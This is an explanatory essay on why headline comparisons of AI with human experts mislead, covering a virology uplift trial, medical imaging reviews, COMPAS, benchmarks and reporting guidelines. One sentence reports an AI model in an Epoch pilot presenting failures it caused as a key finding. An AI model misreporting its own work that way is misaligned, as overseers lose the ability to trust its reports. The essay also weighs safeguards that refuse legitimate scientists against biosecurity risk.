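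Poor laboratory technique alone doesn't explain the AI group's failures, because many of the novices used the wrong materials or method. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and chats. In the cloning task, people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis credited 56 members of the AI group with requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate of the practical step may have been as high as 41%.

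Many of these wrong choices followed bad advice from the models. This weakens the idea that practical skill was the main barrier. It also counts against the test score, because a model that beats 94% of virologists on expert-written questions can still give a beginner poor written advice on a closely related task.

### What the trial could not rule out

The trial was large for its kind but too small to estimate AI's effect on its main outcome precisely. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group did, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes to show a significant advantage, a success rate about two and a half times as high. The confidence interval for the effect includes a 75% reduction and a 160% increase.

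The result should change a reader's mind somewhat. Four successes with AI and five without is about 0.42 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as if it makes no difference. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 30%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives about 14%. The other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better, would raise these figures somewhat.

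Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect. This is plausible, but the better advice has not yet been shown to improve laboratory work. *RSP Evaluations* describes a virology trial with newer models, in which people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But that trial was a planning exercise, so it doesn't establish how people would perform in a laboratory.

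The trial's results could also be too reassuring, because participants could not study outside the sessions and a determined person could take longer than eight weeks. They could instead be too alarming, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because they think some forms need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this concern some support even without AI, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard.

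### Why a company might act on weak evidence

A researcher who wants to know whether AI is as good as a virologist should wait for strong evidence before drawing a conclusion. A company deciding on safeguards has to compare the harm from safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary with the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them.

Suppose unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit of harm, by refusing requests from legitimate scientists and taking up engineering work, and a lack of safeguards would do 100 units if the model did help people cause harm. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance of such help is above about 1%. Doctors set a low threshold for a dangerous cancer for the same reason. A chance of 30%, or even 14%, is far above 1%, though it would be a poor basis for announcing that AI turns novices into virologists.

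The figure of 100 is invented, and the true ratio is hard to estimate. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Nobody has observed such a result, but their opinion suggests why even a modest chance of a large effect matters.

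The test is also faster than the trial. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week before its release. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time the models it used were out of date. In a piece published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors discusses what such trials can contribute to safety testing. Such trials can show whether test scores predict real help, but they are too slow to be the only check before each release.

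A knowledge test is more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. If a model answers freely and scores far below virologists, it probably can't give a novice much expert help. If it outscores them, the test no longer supports that conclusion, but nobody has yet shown that the model actually helps novices. Anthropic's statement that it can no longer rule out a danger fits this use of the score well.

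Caution also has drawbacks, because the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and antivirals. SecureBio measured part of this trade-off for GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 99% of harmless biology questions and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. On that test, at least, it could have refused more of the high-risk questions before refusing many harmless ones. If safeguards blocked a large share of legitimate research, a company would need better evidence of danger than a VCT score to justify them.

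## What the cases share and how common the faults are

The six comparisons come from different fields, but their headline figures depended on the same few choices by researchers.

| | Threshold | Base rate | Case mix | Scoring rule | Comparison group | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Three different rules across nine studies | Under 1% in practice, about 25% in one laboratory test | Ordinary screening, enriched sets, or only cancers that readers missed | Depends on length of follow-up | First reader, both readers, or six US radiologists | 500 mammograms to 105,934 women |
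| Reoffending | 50% risk, or any medium or high score | 48% for any arrest, 11% for violence | Mainly defendants from one Florida county | Accuracy | Online volunteers, not judges | 1,000 defendants |
| o1 and physicians | None | Every patient had something to diagnose | Puzzles, teaching cases, admitted emergency patients | Credit for a right answer anywhere in a list | Mostly doctors from earlier studies | 5 to 143 cases |
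| Microsoft's system | None | Every puzzle patient was ill | Puzzles, then emergency cases | One final diagnosis | Generalists, with or without references | 304 puzzles, of which doctors did 56 in 2025 |
| GPT-4 on the bar exam | Pass mark, usually 270 | Not applicable | Standard exam questions | Percentile | February candidates, mostly repeat takers | One exam |
| Virology test | None | Not applicable | Hard questions only | No credit unless the whole answer is right | Virologists working alone | 322 questions |

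In breast screening, the threshold affected the results most, and a looser one raised both sensitivity and false alarms. Adjusting the threshold locally cut one UK programme's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. In the reoffending experiments, the low base rate of violence mattered most. It raised COMPAS's accuracy from 65% to 89%, which was no better than always predicting "no".

The scoring rule had the largest effect on o1's diagnostic lists, which scored 52% when only the first diagnosis counted and 78.3% when any diagnosis on the list counted. Microsoft's system was 3.8 times as accurate as the doctors, but 1.7 times as accurate when the doctors had references and the patients were ordinary ones. GPT-4 fell from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd when Martínez compared it with first-time candidates. In all three cases, the best-known figure was the one most favourable to the AI. All-or-nothing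 scoring on the virology test lowered everyone's marks and probably exaggerated the ratio of o3's score to the virologists' without changing which was higher.

Similar choices can make a system look less capable than it is. Bare instructions lowered GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, and a harsh threshold probably increased the Dane County bail tool's errors.

### Thresholds and lists

COMPAS and the mammography systems are classifiers that score each case, so researchers can match their specificity to a person's after the test. A model that writes free text usually gives no such score. Its result depends on the graders' rules and on how much it writes, so a fairer comparison may require new answers or new grading.

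Ranked lists are an exception, because a grader can choose to count only the first diagnosis, the first two or the first three. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 285 skin images that graded lists this way and also measured specificity.

| Diagnoses counted | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | Dermatologists' specificity |
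|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 52.2% | 93.4% | 79.3% | 90.2% |
| First two | 69.6% | 78.5% | 86.2% | 82.1% |
| First three | 78.3% | 66.1% | 86.2% | 79.5% |

Counting more diagnoses had the same effect as lowering a threshold. The AI with three guesses was almost as sensitive as the dermatologists with one, but its specificity was 66% and theirs was 90%. A grader who ignored false alarms and gave only the AI three guesses would have judged them about equal. The puzzles in the o1 study included no healthy patients, so the researchers could not have made a table like this one.

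### What the audits counted

Striking claims attract critics, so six well-known cases can't show how common these faults are. Systematic reviews are better evidence, because reviewers collect every study they can find on a question and judge them all by the same rules.

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Lancet Digital Health, 2019) covers deep learning, the technique behind most modern image analysis. Its search found 31,587 records from 2012 to mid-2019, including 82 studies that compared AI with health professionals on medical images. Only 25 of the 82 tested the AI on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and only 14 of those 25 tested the AI and the professionals on the same sample.

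In those 14 studies, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the AI and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. Both differences are well within the margins of error. However, the reviewers used only the most accurate set of results from each study, which inflates scores just as choosing the best-looking threshold does, and inflates them more for whichever side had more results to choose from. The review is reasonable evidence that AI and professionals were about equally good at reading images under test conditions, but the evidence comes from only one in six of the studies.

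*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the design and claims of such studies more closely. It found 81 non-randomised studies. Its search covered nearly the same years as the other review's, so the two reviews probably share many studies and their counts are not independent.

| | Studies (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Prospective, following patients from the start of the study | 9 |
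| Tested the AI in a working clinic | 6 |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 14 |
| Made their data public | 4 |
| High risk of bias | 58 |
| Abstract said the AI was at least as good as clinicians | 61 |
| Discussion called for prospective studies or trials | 31 |

A high risk of bias means that the design or analysis could have distorted the result, not that the result was wrong or that the error favoured the AI. The claims are easier to fault. In 23 abstracts, the researchers called the AI superior, and none of the 23 added that prospective trials were still needed. In seven papers, they said that clinics could start using the algorithm, though only two had tested it prospectively in a real clinic.

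Test sets were typically enriched with positive cases. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the median share of positive cases was 44%, so a positive predictive value measured on such a set would be far lower where the condition is rare.

The human groups were small, with a median of five clinicians, four of them experts, and clinicians differ widely. Salinas and colleagues list a study of 157 dermatologists whose individual sensitivities ranged from 40% to 100% on the same 100 images. Suppose clinicians' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is modest by comparison. The average of five clinicians then has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either side, even with unlimited cases. An AI that led five clinicians by eight points might be no better than clinicians in general, or 20 points better.

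Nagendran and colleagues found only two published randomised trials, which had opposite results. One tested an AI system for childhood cataracts on 350 patients at eye clinics in China. The system's diagnoses had been 98% correct in an earlier non-randomised test, but in the trial they were 87% correct, compared with 99% for senior consultants. Its treatment recommendations were correct 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the consultants. In the other trial, 1,058 patients had a colonoscopy with or without an AI system that alerted the doctor to possible polyps. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the system and 20% without it. AI that assists doctors has since also succeeded in the Swedish mammography trial.

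Reviews of particular specialties suggest that studies beyond these 81 also had weak designs. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019, 98% of them retrospective. Salinas and colleagues, who searched up to August 2022, found that 50 of 53 skin cancer studies were retrospective and that 39 tested the AI only on images from the same source as its training data. *Deep Learning in Diagnosis of Dental Anomalies and Diseases* notes that some researchers reported accuracy alone, and that 67 studies gave the positive predictive value but only 16 gave the negative predictive value. The cancer studies in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* had larger comparison groups, with an average of 12 clinicians per model. But that review selected studies that had tested their models on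 outside data, so these are probably among the better ones.

Comparisons of general-purpose models with people have similar problems. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of such models and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between AI and people reliably. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list three of the faults it found: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty. Microsoft's 2025 study and the average scores on the virology test also compare people and models on different questions.

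### Which human?

How AI compares with clinicians at diagnosing skin cancer depends heavily on which clinicians researchers test. Salinas and colleagues pooled 19 studies in which AI and clinicians judged magnified images of skin lesions. Overall, AI had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 77.1%, while clinicians had 79.8% and 73.6%. The table breaks these results down by the clinicians' expertise. The last column gives estimates from the bell-curve model in the mammography example, with the AI's threshold moved until its specificity equals the clinicians'.

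| Clinicians | Studies | Clinicians' sensitivity and specificity | AI's sensitivity and specificity | AI's sensitivity at the clinicians' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 5 | 64.6%, 72.8% | 92.5%, 66.5% | about 90% |
| Non-expert dermatologists | 14 | 76.4%, 67.1% | 85.4%, 78.5% | about 92% |
| Expert dermatologists | 16 | 84.2%, 74.4% | 86.3%, 78.4% | about 89% |
| All | 19 | 79.8%, 73.6% | 87.0%, 77.1% | about 89% |

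The AI's sensitivity was 28 points higher than the generalists', but its specificity was lower, so part of that gap could come from a looser threshold. That part is probably small, since the AI still leads by an estimated 25 points at equal specificity. At equal specificity, its lead over non-expert dermatologists grows from 9 points to about 15, and its lead over experts from 2 points to about 5, because the AI's specificity was also higher in those studies. In this model, the AI separated cancers from harmless lesions about equally well in every row, so most of the variation in its lead comes from differences in how well the doctors did.

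The AI's five-point lead over experts is uncertain because the experts' figures average many individuals, and Oakden-Rayner and Palmer showed that such averages make a group look worse than its members. Salinas and colleagues call the AI and the experts clinically comparable. The generalists' result is also uncertain, with a confidence interval for sensitivity of 47% to 79%. The magnified images may also have put generalists at a disadvantage, since reading them well takes training.

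The information clinicians receive also affects the baseline. In one study in the review, dermatologists first judged magnified images alone, then received close-up photographs and information about the patients. Their sensitivity rose from 77.1% to 84.2%, while their specificity stayed at about 69%. The AI's sensitivity was still higher, at 96.2% with a specificity of 68.8%, but the extra information cut its lead by more than a third.

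### The average person and the best expert

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would show how a model compares with the general public, but most of the public would know very little about a specialist subject such as virology.

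*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much higher baseline, the best human attempt at each task. It tests how well AI models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. Each of the eight tasks gives a fixed research problem and up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The person or model being tested only describes the experiments, and a separate AI carries them out, so programming skill matters less. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and averaged each model's results over six runs.

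Comparing a model's average with the best human attempt can understate the model. Suppose three experts and a model each attempt a task, and all four are equally good, with the same spread of results. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the model would beat the best expert only a quarter of the time. The best attempt also benefits from luck, and across eight tasks the baseline combines the best results of different experts and leaves out their bad ones.

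The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. It used computing time 2.30 times as efficiently as the experts did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model that reaches an expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 counts as twice as efficient. Its final score improved on a deliberately weak solution by only 1.14 times as much as the experts' scores did. These figures are compatible because progress on such problems tends to slow down, so a small difference in final score can correspond to many hours of work.

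The comparison might also understate AI because an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and the model might have done better with a larger budget. On the other hand, it might overstate AI because the tasks were unusually tidy, with a clear score to guide each step. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant and the experts did not face the same condition. The confidence intervals were calculated with the human baseline fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only a few experts per task.

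*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build and improve AI agents, includes two human attempts at each task. The AI system trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead overall. A report that used only the stronger attempt would make the AI look worse. The human participants could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline is people with AI help. The experts in *TasteVal* had to design and interpret their experiments without AI.

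### Scales based on the world population

Romero and colleagues propose replacing these separate comparison groups with one reference group, the population of the world. They took questions with known human success rates from school tests and reasoning tests, and used a language model to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models then estimated what share of the world's people would answer each question correctly, given the results and backgrounds of those who had taken the test. That share, p, determines the question's difficulty:

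level = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people could answer is at level 1, one that 1% could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3. A model would have a level for each ability instead of one "human-level" verdict. Researchers could compare results from different benchmarks and would not have to recruit people for every new test.

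The estimates are the weak point. Romero and colleagues checked them by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking for the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so the adjustment seems to have made things worse. Estimating results for the whole world requires more extrapolation than either check, and no random sample of humanity exists to test those estimates against.

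The steps on the scales are also uneven. The researchers had assumed a base of 10, but their data gave about 32 for questions that involve a large volume of material and about 1 for comprehension and expression. A base near 1 means people do about as well at a high level as at a low one, so the comprehension levels barely measure difficulty.

Even with better calibration, the world's population would not be a demanding standard of comparison in specialist subjects. With a base of 10, level 5 is what one person in 100,000 can do, or about 80,000 people worldwide. A routine virology question could be at that level just because few people have studied virology, so a model that answered it might be no better than an ordinary virologist.

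## How a single number becomes a belief about capability

Few people who hear that AI has matched experts read the study. They read a headline, which may come from a university press release, which may come from the abstract. CheXNet, the pneumonia model that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed, shows how much information can be lost between the study and the headline. In November 2017 a Stanford University team had the model and four radiologists judge the same 420 chest X-rays.

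| Step | Figure or wording | What a reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Result | F1 of 0.435 for the model, 0.387 for the average radiologist and 0.442 for the best one | |
| Abstract | The model exceeds "average radiologist performance" on F1 | One of the four radiologists scored higher than the model |
| University press release | The algorithm can diagnose pneumonia "better than radiologists" | The comparison was with an average of four people, on one measure |
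| Tweet by Andrew Ng, one of the researchers | "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" | The radiologists had one front view per patient and no medical history, and pneumonia is one of many conditions they look for |

Each change of wording is small, but the claim grows from a narrow lead on one task to a threat to a profession.

### Counting the overstatements

Researchers call it spin when a paper's wording makes the results look better than they are. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2023) examined 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning. Twenty-one abstracts recommended using the model in daily practice, and 20 of those models had not been tested on outside data. Of the 71 abstracts that reported how well a model separated patients with and without the outcome, 53 gave no margin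 of error. Nagendran and colleagues found similar overconfidence in the abstracts of studies that compared AI with clinicians.

Press offices can add to the problem. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from UK universities with the papers and news stories on the same research. About 40% of the releases contained more direct advice than the paper. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The study covered health research in general, not AI, and it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news stories. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so universities may have little to lose by being accurate.

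A number can also mislead when everyone copies it correctly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model refused some questions for safety reasons. When the testers passed those questions to another Anthropic model, the score was 93% and ranked second. When they counted refusals as failures, it was 56% and ranked 94th. A headline usually includes only one of these scores and rarely mentions how refusals were counted. Similarly, the claim "up to 4 times more accurate" left out that the doctors compared with Microsoft's system had no reference materials.

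The last step, from headline to general belief, can happen within a single paragraph. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported near-perfect scores on two hard benchmarks and, two sentences later, quoted an OpenAI executive's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The newsletter's writers said they weren't qualified to judge such claims and instead tested the model on their own practical work.

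### How people generalise from one answer

Someone who learns that a model is good at one task has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, but when the two questions seemed related, they generalised from one to the other in consistent ways.

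The researchers give a simple example of how this can go wrong, in which the more capable model leaves its user with more errors. Model A can do arithmetic but no calculus. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees Model A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees Model B succeed at multivariable calculus trusts it with all three subjects and, if the questions are evenly divided among them, gets a third of the answers wrong.

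To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with what people would expect of them. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who requires 99% confidence. The second result is weak because the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and because the expectations came from a statistical model of the participants rather than from people judging GPT-4 itself. The evidence that people generalise in predictable ways is much stronger than the evidence that better models mislead them more.

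### Too much trust on easy tasks, too little on hard ones

People seem to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of them correctly, and its success did not depend on how hard people found a problem. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

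| Chance of a correct answer | Problems easiest for people | Problems hardest for people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual result | about 80% | about 80% |

On average, participants predicted that ChatGPT would score 80%, which was almost exactly right. They overestimated its score by about 10 points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about 15 on the hardest, and these errors roughly cancelled out. In a survey that asked only about overall performance, participants would have appeared well informed.

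The effect of a single result on their expectations also depended on how hard the problem was. By the published estimates, seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Reasoning this way is sensible when judging a person, since someone who solves a hard equation can almost certainly add. It would also explain why a high score on a bar exam or a virology test is so persuasive.

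In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between AI and a person for two types of problem. AI was right 66% of the time on both. People were right 78% of the time on the easy type and 23% on the hard type, so the best plan was to give the hard problems to AI and the easy ones to people. With ten problems of each type, that plan yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from AI alone and 10.1 from people alone. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants still chose AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups were small, but the result suggests that designers can increase overreliance by making a system seem human.

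The opposite error appeared with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice and usually answers well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents some of its useless answers. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that no person would give. The strange answers made people less likely to choose the chatbot afterwards. Of those who saw them, 39% chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike mistakes.

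### Newer experiments

Three studies from 2026 partly support this account. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The system's accuracy differed between the tasks, but for every 10 points higher a participant estimated it at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. An exaggerated first impression from a headline could therefore take a long time to fade.

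*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time AI would save on easy tasks. Participants expected AI to save time on 18 of 24 short tasks. When other people did the tasks, AI saved an average of 26 seconds on the difficult ones and nothing on the easy ones.

The third study goes partly against the theory. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with the errors either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error and 21 cents after five, but bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents)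 and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers suggest that the pattern was easy to notice in either case. If so, people can learn where an unfamiliar tool fails when they see enough of its results in order, but people who read only a headline don't see those results.

### Radiologists ten years after the forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind systems like CheXNet, made a well-known forecast in 2016, a year before CheXNet. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

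Those ten years are now over, and by 2025 demand for radiologists had risen. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Vacancy rates were at a record high, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, even though it used AI widely.

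The forecast combined a claim about reading images with a claim about jobs, and the first has held up better. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI helped radiologists find more cancers with far less reading, but it did not replace them. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The claim about jobs also depends on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors order. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, carry out procedures and supervise trainees. If AI halved the reading time, the total work would fall by 18%, and a 22% increase in the number of patients would restore it. Faster and cheaper reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. Nobody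 knows how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI, so these figures don't show that it had no effect on employment. But following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. Training takes about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, just as hospitals were struggling to find them.

### Two tied models at work

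Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

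Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the scoring in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of an earlier round. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI, and 65% means that someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

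The two models can tie on the index and still differ by 17 points at work because an index averages their strengths and weaknesses together. The same was true of their predecessors. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software.

Epoch's result doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general, either. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the earlier round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, though they judged it bad at software engineering. A buyer who chose a model by either ranking would be relying on results from a mix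 of work that isn't their own.

Epoch's test can also make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models master them keeps the test hard, but the score then leaves out work that AI has already taken over. The 100% standard is also an expectation rather than a measured human score. Employees' first drafts need revision too, so it would be useful to know how many would score 100%.

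### The case for taking scores seriously

Ignoring benchmark scores because of these problems would have led to poor forecasts in recent years. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discounts many results because of leaked questions, faulty answer keys and companies that grade their own models. It still concludes that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above within one to two years. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's systems scored 28 of 42 points, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025 a Google model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The problems were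 new each year, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

Sceptics who were right about current models have often been wrong about the next ones. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argued that there was strong evidence that language models could not learn to do many cognitive tasks robustly. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, among the more durable human advantages. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, said that the model had used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

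Some of the sceptics' observations still hold. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment with simpler puzzles of the same kind. When people solved a puzzle, they could state the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the AI models. A correct answer was therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. But that finding was about how the models reached their answers, and it gave no reason to expect their scores to stop rising.

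Performance on paid work has risen too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models do so substantially more often than their predecessors. On Epoch's tasks, Anthropic's best model went from 65% in the October report to 82% in November. OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%, even though its score on the index rose. If the two rounds are comparable, a rising index was a good guide to progress on work tasks for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's.

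The remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, users have fewer obvious failures to learn from. In Vafa and colleagues' data, people were more likely to change their minds about a model after a wrong answer than after a right one.

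## What a trustworthy comparison must report

Anyone with the full results behind these headlines could have corrected most of the exaggeration. For more than twenty years, medical researchers have been writing reporting guidelines for this purpose, which are checklists of what authors should disclose, such as how they chose the patients. Authors who follow one can still run a poor study, but readers are more likely to notice.

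### A guideline for each kind of claim

Which guideline applies depends on the claim. For a claim that an AI system detects a disease as well as a doctor, which concerns diagnostic accuracy, the relevant guideline is STARD-AI. It appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. An earlier protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, says the guideline was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms before any guideline dealt specifically with AI, which made the studies hard to judge or compare. STARD-AI builds on STARD 2015, a list of 30 items for studies of any medical test.

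TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a health care guideline for prediction models, which estimate the probability that a person has a condition or will develop one. COMPAS makes similar estimates about crime, which the guideline isn't meant for. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2024, adapts TRIPOD+AI to large language models, whose answers can change from one attempt to the next.

DECIDE-AI is for the first use of a system in live care, the stage that the Swedish melanoma app has now reached. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists DECIDE-AI's main concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, as reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, requires authors to describe "the intended users of the AI system" and how it will fit into patients' care.

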